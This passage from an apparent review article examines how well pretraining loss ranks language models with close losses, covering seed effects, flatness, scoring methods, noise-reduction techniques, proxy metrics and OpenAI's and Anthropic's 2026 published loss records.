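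A 5% band is wide for comparing models with close losses, so Yang and Park also ran a stricter test. For each of 266 seeds, they fine-tuned the first checkpoint whose held-out loss was within 0.005 of 0.960. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. These accuracies correlated at 0.84 with those from the same seeds' final checkpoints, so the differences between seeds already existed at the matched loss and lasted through the rest of pretraining.

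This variation comes from the seed, so it looks like the seed noise described in the previous section. It is noise when a developer is choosing between two recipes, because another run would draw another seed, but it is a real difference between two finished models. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in accuracy.

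They also tested whether the difference lay in the models' predictions or in their internal activations. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's predictions brought their next-token probabilities closer to the good model's, but accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 7%. Training them to imitate its activations raised accuracy to 28% and 27%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it agrees with the look-up table result that models can match in the predictions that determine the loss but differ in the activations that later training builds on.

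These models were tiny and their world was artificial. Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with public models trained on ordinary text, using ten seeds at each of two sizes. They taught the models invented facts about where people live and then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Copying activations from a strong model again helped weak ones, but they could not identify which property of the activations makes a model good. Nobody has run the matched-loss test on large models.

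### Does flatness explain the difference?

If flatness were what loss leaves out, a developer could rank models with similar losses better by measuring both. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tried this in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four companies' tasks, using various learning rates and batch sizes, and scored 220 of the resulting models with an automated judge. They estimated flatness by the Fisher trace, which equals the trace of the Hessian when a model fits its data well.

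For a fixed model and fine-tuning method, lower validation loss went with higher quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. But on two tasks, where eight runs of one model had losses in a narrow range, the correlation almost vanished. Among models with matched loss, flatness did not reliably predict which were better, and in one of the four groups the flatter models did worse.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use flatness as a second measure, but it is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues. Here the loss was measured on the fine-tuning data and the models were tested on the same task, whereas Liu and colleagues matched pretraining losses and tested on other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues also note this. When they compared only pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run scored higher in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the group.

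They also tested how well the models still followed general instructions after fine-tuning. Across eight models trained with two different optimizers, this ability had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the Fisher trace and −0.36 with loss. Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is in the direction Liu and colleagues would predict.

The broader view does not depend on flatness. Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to how close together the best settings for different sources are, and Yang and Park attribute theirs to the geometry of the activations. Any of these explanations could be wrong, but the matched models still behaved differently.

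### Probability given to wrong answers

Loss and accuracy can diverge more simply on multiple-choice tests, without any fine-tuning. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace how a score is calculated. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of all possible text, then divides it by the total probability of the listed options. Finally, the model gets the question right if no other option has a higher probability.

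The loss on the right answer depends only on the starting probability. Accuracy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Here are three invented models answering one question:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (right) | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.400 |
| Probability of B | 0.295 | 0.312 | 0.450 |
| Probability of C | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.080 |
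| Probability of D | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.050 |
| Probability of all other text | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| Loss on the right answer (nats) | 1.204 | 1.184 | 0.916 |
| Answer chosen | A | B | B |

Model Y assigns more probability to the right answer than model X does, so its loss on that answer is 0.02 nats lower. But it raises the probability of the wrong answer B by more, so it gets the question wrong. Model Z has a far lower loss than either and also gets the question wrong.

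If the four options take up all the probability, the model always answers correctly when the right answer has a probability above 0.5 and always answers incorrectly when it has one below 0.25. Between those values, which correspond to losses of 0.69 and 1.39 nats, the loss on the right answer does not determine whether the model gets the question right.

Real models often behave this way. Schaeffer and colleagues examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests and calculated, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, when they scored models by the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead used the right answer's share of the total probability of the options, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of questions. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

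Wrong answers tend to gain probability along with the right one, plausibly because a better model gives more probability to any option that fits the subject. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous metric that also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers, did not restore the close relation with compute.

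The researchers argue that these fluctuations do not cancel over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result or leave it alone. This shows why accuracy cannot be calculated from average probabilities alone, but two models with equal loss could still have similar accuracy if they divide probability among wrong answers in much the same way overall. Suppose that on 10% of ARC-Challenge's 1,165 questions, exactly one of two equally good models is right, and chance decides which. Their scores would then typically differ by about 0.9 points. A larger difference would require one model to favour tempting wrong answers more consistently, perhaps because its training text repeats more common misconceptions. The study compared models across a wide range of compute, so it does not show how often this happens between models with close losses.

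### How often the relation is regular

If loss captured everything that mattered, we might expect scores on most tests to improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had used. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a linear law, meaning that they lay close to a straight line when plotted against an exponential transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend.

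The 39% figure shows that forecasts from loss often fail, but it does not show which explanation is right. Like the poor forecasts that Gadre and colleagues made for single tests, an irregular curve does not mean that models with equal loss have unequal scores. Very noisy scores, which the noise explanation would predict, could also make a curve irregular.

Small changes in set-up can change which models look better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The models and their scores were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of validation text alone reversed the conclusion. This affects comparisons between models trained on different data, where even those who defend the link between loss and capability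 expect problems.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tests that both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues had used. The two projects shared some training datasets but differed in details such as model architecture and question format. On three of the ten tests, the trends differed between the projects. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which had used more answer choices per question. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. A developer therefore cannot use a curve from one project to rank models in another. Some of the differences between the projects were in the test itself, however, so these results do not prove that models with equal loss had unequal abilities.

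On BoolQ, the third test, scores showed no trend in the models from Magnusson and colleagues but did show one in the models from Gadre and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the first group's range of losses, which was too narrow for the trend to be visible. Two models whose losses differ by a few hundredths of a nat cover a much narrower range still.

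## Whether close models are ranked wrongly, and what helps

When all the models in a comparison have similar losses, the correlation between loss and score falls, even if loss predicts each score as well as before. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. So a high correlation across models with very different losses doesn't mean that loss will correctly rank two models whose losses are close.

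### Range restriction

Suppose scores follow a straight line when plotted against loss, with some random scatter around it. Let r be the strength of the correlation in a varied group of models (ignoring its sign). Let u be the standard deviation of the losses in a narrower group, divided by the standard deviation in the varied group. If the slope and the amount of scatter are the same in both groups, the correlation in the narrower group is

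r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In a hypothetical group of models, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.95 with loss, so their scatter around the fitted line has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The last column of the table assumes that losses and scores are normally distributed.

| Spread of losses, compared with the full group | Correlation | Scatter (points) | Pairs that loss ranks correctly |
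|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.95 | 3.1 | 90% |
| Half | 0.84 | 3.1 | 81% |
| A tenth | 0.29 | 3.1 | 59% |
| A twentieth | 0.15 | 3.1 | 55% |

In this example, as the losses get closer, the errors grow relative to the differences between the models, though not in points, and more pairs end up in the wrong order.

The evidence on real models also supports these two senses of "errors grow", but gives little reason to think that errors grow in points. The error in a forecast of one model's score doesn't depend on which model a developer compares it with. The error in the difference between two forecasts may even shrink when the models are similar, because their forecasts are more likely to share errors.

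Range restriction doesn't explain where the scatter comes from. The table would look the same whether the scatter is noise, which would disappear if developers averaged over enough runs and questions, or a real difference between models that loss doesn't measure.

### Nine runs with close losses

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* shows how loss ranks some real models whose losses are close. Its author, Min, trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens. The loss varied very little across three different billion-token samples, with a standard deviation between 0.0002 and 0.003 nats, depending on the batch size.

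One experiment compared ordinary training at two batch sizes with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of processors train separate copies of a model for a while and then combine them. The table shows three sets of runs, each with the same number of parameter updates.

| Updates | Method | Loss (nats) | Average accuracy on eight tests | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,907 | Batch of 512 | 3.221 | 42.70% | 35.02% |
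| 1,907 | Batch of 1,024 | 3.226 | 42.55% | 36.41% |
| 1,907 | DiLoCo | 3.217 | 43.17% | 38.09% |
| 3,815 | Batch of 512 | 3.137 | 44.93% | 40.50% |
| 3,815 | Batch of 1,024 | 3.128 | 45.16% | 39.86% |
| 3,815 | DiLoCo | 3.139 | 45.88% | 42.71% |
| 5,722 | Batch of 512 | 3.091 | 45.72% | 40.71% |
| 5,722 | Batch of 1,024 | 3.122 | 45.56% | 43.20% |
| 5,722 | DiLoCo | 3.128 | 46.97% | 45.81% |

The three sets contain nine pairs of models, with loss gaps from 0.002 to 0.037 nats. The model with the lower loss had the higher average accuracy in five pairs, and the higher HellaSwag accuracy in only two.

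All four reversals in average accuracy involve DiLoCo. They are weaker evidence than they appear because Min tried four versions of DiLoCo and reported the best result for each measure separately, so the loss and accuracy in one row may come from different models. In all three pairs without DiLoCo, the model with lower loss has higher average accuracy.

The HellaSwag results are harder to dismiss. Loss ranks the two batch sizes wrongly in all three sets, and the accuracies differ by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Seed noise on HellaSwag was only 0.1 to 0.2 points in the larger models that Madaan and colleagues trained. But the batch-size comparison uses single runs of smaller models, whose scores may be noisier. Min describes it as one of the few experiments in which loss and test results consistently disagreed.

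### Twenty-five data recipes

The largest body of evidence on ranking comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who studied the slightly different question of how often a developer can identify the better of two data recipes by training small models on both.

They trained 1,050 models, using 25 recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They completed all three runs at the largest size but stopped the second and third runs of smaller models early. Some recipes used entirely different text collections, such as C4 and Dolma. Others were similar to each other, such as Dolma with and without code, or the same web pages after a stricter or looser quality filter.

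The better recipe in each pair was the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and three runs. The simplest way to predict the better recipe was to train one small model on each and choose the recipe whose model scored higher. With 150-million-parameter models, this method was right for about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

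Decision accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but it varied a lot between tests. Models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute made useful predictions on ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag needed far more compute. On BoolQ, predictions were little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large models.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, including the two-step method. None made better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Their standard two-step version missed the large models' scores by 3.1 points on average, and the best version missed by 2.6. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which reanalyses the same models, the average accuracies of the best and worst recipes were only 7.6 points apart. (The errors are for single tests and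 the 7.6 points are for an average, so the comparison is rough.)

Extrapolation should have an advantage over ranking at a single size, because only extrapolation can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. The recipes' scores often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Since ranking at one size was right about 80% of the time, most pairs of recipes must have kept the same order.

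### How often the order is right for a given gap

Mistakes should be most common between recipes with similar scores. No published study seems to break down decision accuracy by the size of the score gap, although the results needed to do so are public.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* comes closest to addressing whether close models are ranked wrongly. It considers a developer who picks only the top-ranked recipe. A ranking could put the worst recipe first, have all the others in the right order, and still be right about 276 of the 300 pairs, a decision accuracy of 92%. None of the smaller sizes had a decision accuracy above 89%, so a high decision accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice. Even the 0.977 correlation for the 530-million-parameter models didn't rule out choosing the worst recipe.

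A rough estimate can stand in for the missing breakdown. If the 25 recipes' average accuracies are normally distributed, a range of 7.6 points suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A decision accuracy of 80% then implies a correlation of about 0.81 between the small models' scores and the large models' scores. The chance of choosing correctly would be:

| True difference in average accuracy (points) | Chance of choosing the better recipe |
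|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

On these assumptions, pairs of models less than one point apart in accuracy make up 29% of all pairs but more than half of the mistakes. A developer who makes one of those mistakes loses less than a point of accuracy.

Some apparent mistakes may be correct choices, because the large models' scores are noisy too. If one run's average score has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as in the 3-billion-parameter models described earlier, then averages over three runs would put two recipes that truly differ by 0.1 points in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Even a perfect prediction method would therefore not reach 100% decision accuracy.

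### The signal-to-noise ratio

Whether a test can rank models depends on how much their scores differ compared with how much one model's score varies by chance. Heineman and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of all the models

noise = standard deviation over one run's last checkpoints / average over those checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

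Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 38% on a test, with an average of 34%. If a typical run's last checkpoints average 34% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal is 0.235, the noise is 0.0147 and the ratio is 16.

The researchers calculated this ratio for smaller models trained on the 25 recipes, then used the same models to predict which recipes would do better at a billion parameters. Across tests, the ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, because both matter. HellaSwag, for example, has less noise than ARC-Challenge, but the models' scores on it are also closer together.

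This result is good evidence that ranking depends on how large the errors are relative to the gap. The figure of 0.791 may be slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that gave the highest correlation, but many of the others gave similar results.

The ratio is less informative about a particular pair of close models, because the signal depends only on the highest and lowest scores. On ARC-Challenge, the ratio for billion-parameter models was 6.6. If the 25 scores were evenly spaced, neighbouring models would be 0.28 standard deviations apart, and comparing one checkpoint of each would rank them correctly about 58% of the time. On HellaSwag, where the ratio was 11.8, this would rise to 64%. The real chances would probably be lower, since this noise includes only the variation between checkpoints of one run.

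Noise also affects forecasts of a single model's score. When Heineman and colleagues forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tests, the errors tended to be larger on tests where the model's scores were noisier (a correlation of 0.653). They suggest that a forecast's error can't reliably be smaller than the noise in the score being predicted, so a smaller error is probably luck.

### Ways to reduce noise

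The remedy that takes the least compute is to average scores over a run's last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues did this for both the 60-million-parameter models used for prediction and the billion-parameter models they were trying to rank. Checkpoint averaging raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when they combined 30 tests into a single mean score. The effects on individual tests were mostly smaller. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag but fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on Social IQa. These scores were in bits per byte, which is usually less noisy than accuracy, so there was less noise for averaging to remove.

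Averaging over checkpoints matters more on some tests than others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues measured the effect of an early phase of training on artificial bracket sequences, for 12 combinations of model size and training data. They compared the effect at the final checkpoint with the average effect over six checkpoints from the second half of training. For average accuracy on ten tests, the two estimates always had the same sign. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, they had opposite signs in six of the 12 cases. In one of these, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points while the average showed a loss of 0.3.

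Developers can also drop the noisy parts of a test. Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On a test generated by a program called AutoBencher, using only the top six subjects raised it by 5 points.

A shorter test can work better, even though more questions normally mean less noise, because a subject that barely separates good models from bad ones adds noise without adding much signal. Some subjects also contain mistakes. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. However, the shorter test no longer covers the same knowledge, and subjects that work well for one group of models may work less well for another.

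Developers can also match random seeds, giving the two runs they compare the same initial parameters and, where possible, the same data order. Good or bad luck then tends to affect both runs and partly cancels in the comparison. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for three seeds with 3-billion-parameter models, and the gain in average score varied about a third as much as it would have if the runs had been independent. A reduction that large would cut the number of runs needed to a ninth, so detecting a gap of 0.01 nats on ARC-Challenge would take about 15 runs per recipe instead of 132.

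Matching seeds helped less on the individual tests than on their average. On eight of the ten, the gain still varied at least 80% as much as it would have between independent runs. Matching clearly helped only on COPA and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With only three seeds, the large reduction in noise for the average could be partly luck. Matching seeds is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort, but it may not remove most of the noise.

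Poorly chosen training settings can also cause wrong rankings, and averaging over more runs doesn't fix this. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that training the small models with much lower learning rates than usual helps. At standard rates, the rank correlation between small and large models' results across data recipes was below 0.75. At the lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. If the results are normally distributed, the share of pairs ranked correctly rises from about 78% to 88%. The lower rates probably help because a standard learning rate suits some recipes better than others, so the ranking partly reflects the learning rate rather than the data.

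Averaging, dropping noisy subjects and matching seeds all make a comparison more precise without giving the developer new information about the models. The gains from these methods show that noise causes some wrong rankings, but not that it causes all of them, because a more precise test would also reveal any real differences between models with equal loss.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

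A continuous metric based on the probability of the right answer can detect an improvement too small to change which answer a model picks. Magnusson and colleagues used such metrics on small models to predict which recipes would give large models higher accuracy. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, more than 80% of the predictions were right, using 0.01% of the large models' compute. Using these metrics instead of accuracy helped most on the programming tests, where the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful.

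The advantage didn't last. Once the models used for prediction had more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy tended to predict the winner better than the probability of the right answer did, and so did continuous metrics that also penalize a model for the probability it gives to wrong answers.

This pattern suggests that both noise and missing information matter. Small models' accuracy is very noisy, so a smoother measure does better even if it ignores wrong answers. Larger models' accuracy is more reliable, so ignoring wrong answers becomes a disadvantage, because they also help determine whether a model gets a question right.

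Heineman and colleagues report larger gains from a similar change. They replaced each test's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer and used 150-million-parameter models to predict how billion-parameter models would rank. The signal-to-noise ratios in the table are for the billion-parameter models.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
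|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These gains probably overstate how much the change helps a developer who cares about accuracy. The researchers compute decision accuracy by scoring the small and large models with the same metric, so the last column seems to show how well small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. That is easier than predicting which model will answer more questions correctly.

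Results on mathematics support this reading. Magnusson and colleagues found that no metric they tried on small models could predict which recipe would have higher accuracy on two mathematics tests. When they instead tried to predict the probability that large models gave to the right answer, decision accuracy rose above 80%.

The table also shows that removing noise doesn't remove every mistake. On Minerva MATH, a ratio of 88.6 would put 25 evenly spaced models almost four standard deviations apart, so checkpoint noise would hardly ever reverse two neighbours. Yet 10% of pairs still changed order between the small and large models. Unless the small models were much noisier, or scores were bunched closely together, some recipes really did overtake others as the models grew, and measuring the small models more precisely can't prevent mistakes of that kind.

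The bits per byte of correct answers provide some information that pretraining loss doesn't, because they measure how well a model predicts the text that matters for a test. They are less noisy than accuracy, but they leave out how much probability the model gives the wrong answers.

### Measures taken from expert solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues give a model a worked solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and look at how the model predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones.

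For each token, the researchers record ten quantities, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether that token is in the top five, and how spread out the probabilities are. They then average each quantity over the solution in eight ways, such as giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 measures from a single pass through the solution, and the model doesn't have to write any answers.

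The main experiment ranked 18 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The researchers fitted a weighted combination of the 80 measures to the results on four tests, using a random 60% of the models. They used this combination to rank all 18 models on the other two tests, and repeated the process for every possible pair of left-out tests.

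| Method | Average rank correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure, chosen on the other tests | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that about 62% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.81 means that about 81% are.

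This is a large improvement, but it doesn't refute the view that loss is enough when the data are held fixed. The 18 models came from six families and had six kinds of post-training, which is further training after pretraining to improve a model at tasks such as reasoning. Because the models differed in both pretraining data and later training, Lourie and colleagues would not expect loss to rank them well. The families may also use different tokenizers, which would distort the comparison if the losses were per token.

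Unlike the loss, the combination was fitted to real test scores, including those of some of the models it later ranked. This advantage may explain part of its success, because the fitting could capture which measures go with high scores on hard tests.

The results suggest that measuring loss on the right text is not enough to make it work well. Ordinary loss on the expert solutions is one of the 80 measures, and even when Patel and colleagues chose the best single measure using all the test scores, its average correlation was only 0.62. Three measures chosen in the same way reached 0.88. So averaging a model's predictions into one loss seems to discard useful information, whichever text a developer uses.

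Patel and colleagues avoided some of these complications in a second experiment, which applied their measures to the models trained on the 25 data recipes. These models had no post-training, and models of the same size shared one design. The best measure was whether the expert's token was in the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using only models with 4 million parameters and about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking recipes by the small models' test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. However, the researchers picked this measure after seeing how all 80 performed, so it might do less well on new recipes.

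In a third experiment, they forecast the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points with their measures and 5.9 points with loss on general text. Their measures did better on seven of the ten tests, but the forecast from loss was almost exact on ARC-Easy, where theirs was off by 4.9 points. An error of 2.4 points is still far larger than the expected difference in accuracy between two models with close losses.

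Unlike checkpoint averaging or matched seeds, the expert-solution measures add information that average loss lacks. But they depend only on a model's predictions, so they couldn't detect a difference that exists only in the internal activations, such as the one Yang and Park found to affect fine-tuning.

None of these experiments tests the measures on the models in dispute, which are trained on the same data and have almost equal losses. A researcher could train several such models with different optimizers, repeat each run with enough seeds to measure its accuracy precisely, and check whether the measures predict which models are more accurate. If they did, loss would be missing something that affects accuracy even when the data is the same. If the models' accuracies were equal after enough runs, the reversals seen in single runs would have been noise.

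## What small loss differences say about frontier models

Researchers could repeat many of the training runs described so far because the models were small. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, cost too much to train repeatedly, and their developers rarely share the losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, published their models' losses.

### OpenAI's record

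On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but had no further training. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own code. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff call this code their best held-out text, because they know it isn't publicly available.

The values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A Chinese account, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), reports which abilities Pachocki connects with them.

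| Loss (nats) | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model Pachocki doesn't name | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

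Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. A company would not train a model past a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal would require loss to show reliably which models are past the limit.

Pachocki trusts loss partly for the theoretical reason that intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and most other techniques only harness that intelligence. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a good predictor can give likely tokens short codes. A million tokens would compress to about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 nats (1.31 bits) per token, and to about 137 kilobytes at 0.76 nats.

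The other reason is the track record in the table. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well loss still correlates with how capable models seem in practice.

The track record is good evidence that a much lower loss brings new abilities, but weaker evidence that a particular loss brings a particular ability, because people matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name any abilities either, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

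It is also unclear how much a small fall in loss improves ability at different points in the record. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss of the text, and that small falls could bring large gains in ability as models get close to it. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.75 nats would remove 6% of the loss that models could still eliminate if the irreducible loss were 0.60 nats, but less than 2% if it were 0.20 nats.

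### The trend and its break

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper describes 13 models and fits two connected straight lines to their losses, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast.

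A gap of 0.01 nats represents five and a half months of progress at the earlier rate and about three weeks at the later rate.

The acceleration is too large to be noise in the loss, but its size depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times. The size is uncertain partly because the earlier losses don't lie close to a straight line. The loss fell by 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The fitted rate of 0.022 nats a year therefore averages a sudden drop and a long plateau.

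If the line is extended at 0.156 nats a year, getting from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about five to six months. But if the later rate were anywhere from four to ten times 0.022 nats a year, it could take three to eleven months.

The recent rate may not last, either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date. That plot would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

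### Gaps between neighbouring models

OpenAI appears to have published one value for each model, without error bars or repeated training runs. Readers therefore have to estimate how large a gap must be to be meaningful.

Seed noise is probably a small part of the error. If it is the same percentage of the loss as in the repeated runs of Agrusa and colleagues, it would give the difference between two models' losses a standard deviation of about 0.0005 nats. The choice of text could matter more, since OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz, that it has little held-out data. If the sample has 100,000 tokens and the losses on single tokens vary as much as in the earlier example, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.003 nats.

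The table compares several gaps with that invented error. The more precise losses and the scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The scores are on AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Models | Losses (nats) | Gap (nats) | Gap in standard errors | Capability scores |
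|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.99 and 0.91 | 0.08 | 27 | Not given |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.91 and 0.904 | 0.006 | 2 | Not given for GPT-4; 127 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 and 0.904 | 0 | 0 | 127 and 142.5 |
| o1 and o3 | 0.904 and 0.902 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 142.5 and 149 |
| o3 and GPT-4.5 | 0.902 and 0.876 | 0.026 | 9 | 149 and 137 |

GPT-4 clearly predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-3.5 did. Even if the true standard error were five times the estimate, the gap would still be more than five standard errors.

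The order of GPT-4 and GPT-4o is much less certain. GPT-4's loss is rounded, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.011 nats. The two models also use different tokenizers, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokenizer split the code into 1% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss per token would be about 0.009 nats higher for equally good predictions, which is more than the gap in the table.

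The loss gap between o1 and o3 is too small to show which has the better base model, or whether their base models differ at all. Yet o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1 on the capability index, and o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible difference in loss. If these models were built on the same base model, or on slightly updated versions of it, their losses would be nearly equal regardless of later training.

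GPT-4.5 and o3 are the most informative pair. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 nats lower, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain, so it probably was better at predicting the code. But it scores 12 points lower than o3 on the capability index. Measuring the loss more precisely would not fix this wrong ranking, because the losses may well rank the base models correctly, and the finished models differ in what their developers did after pretraining.

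These gaps are tiny compared with the fall of about 0.23 nats from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Changing any one value by 0.005 nats would hardly affect the overall trend, but it could reverse the order of GPT-4 and GPT-4o or of o1 and o3.

A bias that grew over time would be more serious than random error because it could distort the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause of such a bias is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code by more than it improved their other abilities.

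### Abilities added after pretraining

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI with a loss curve for Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on loss alone.

The main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and developers reward successful attempts. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss, according to oaoage, but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

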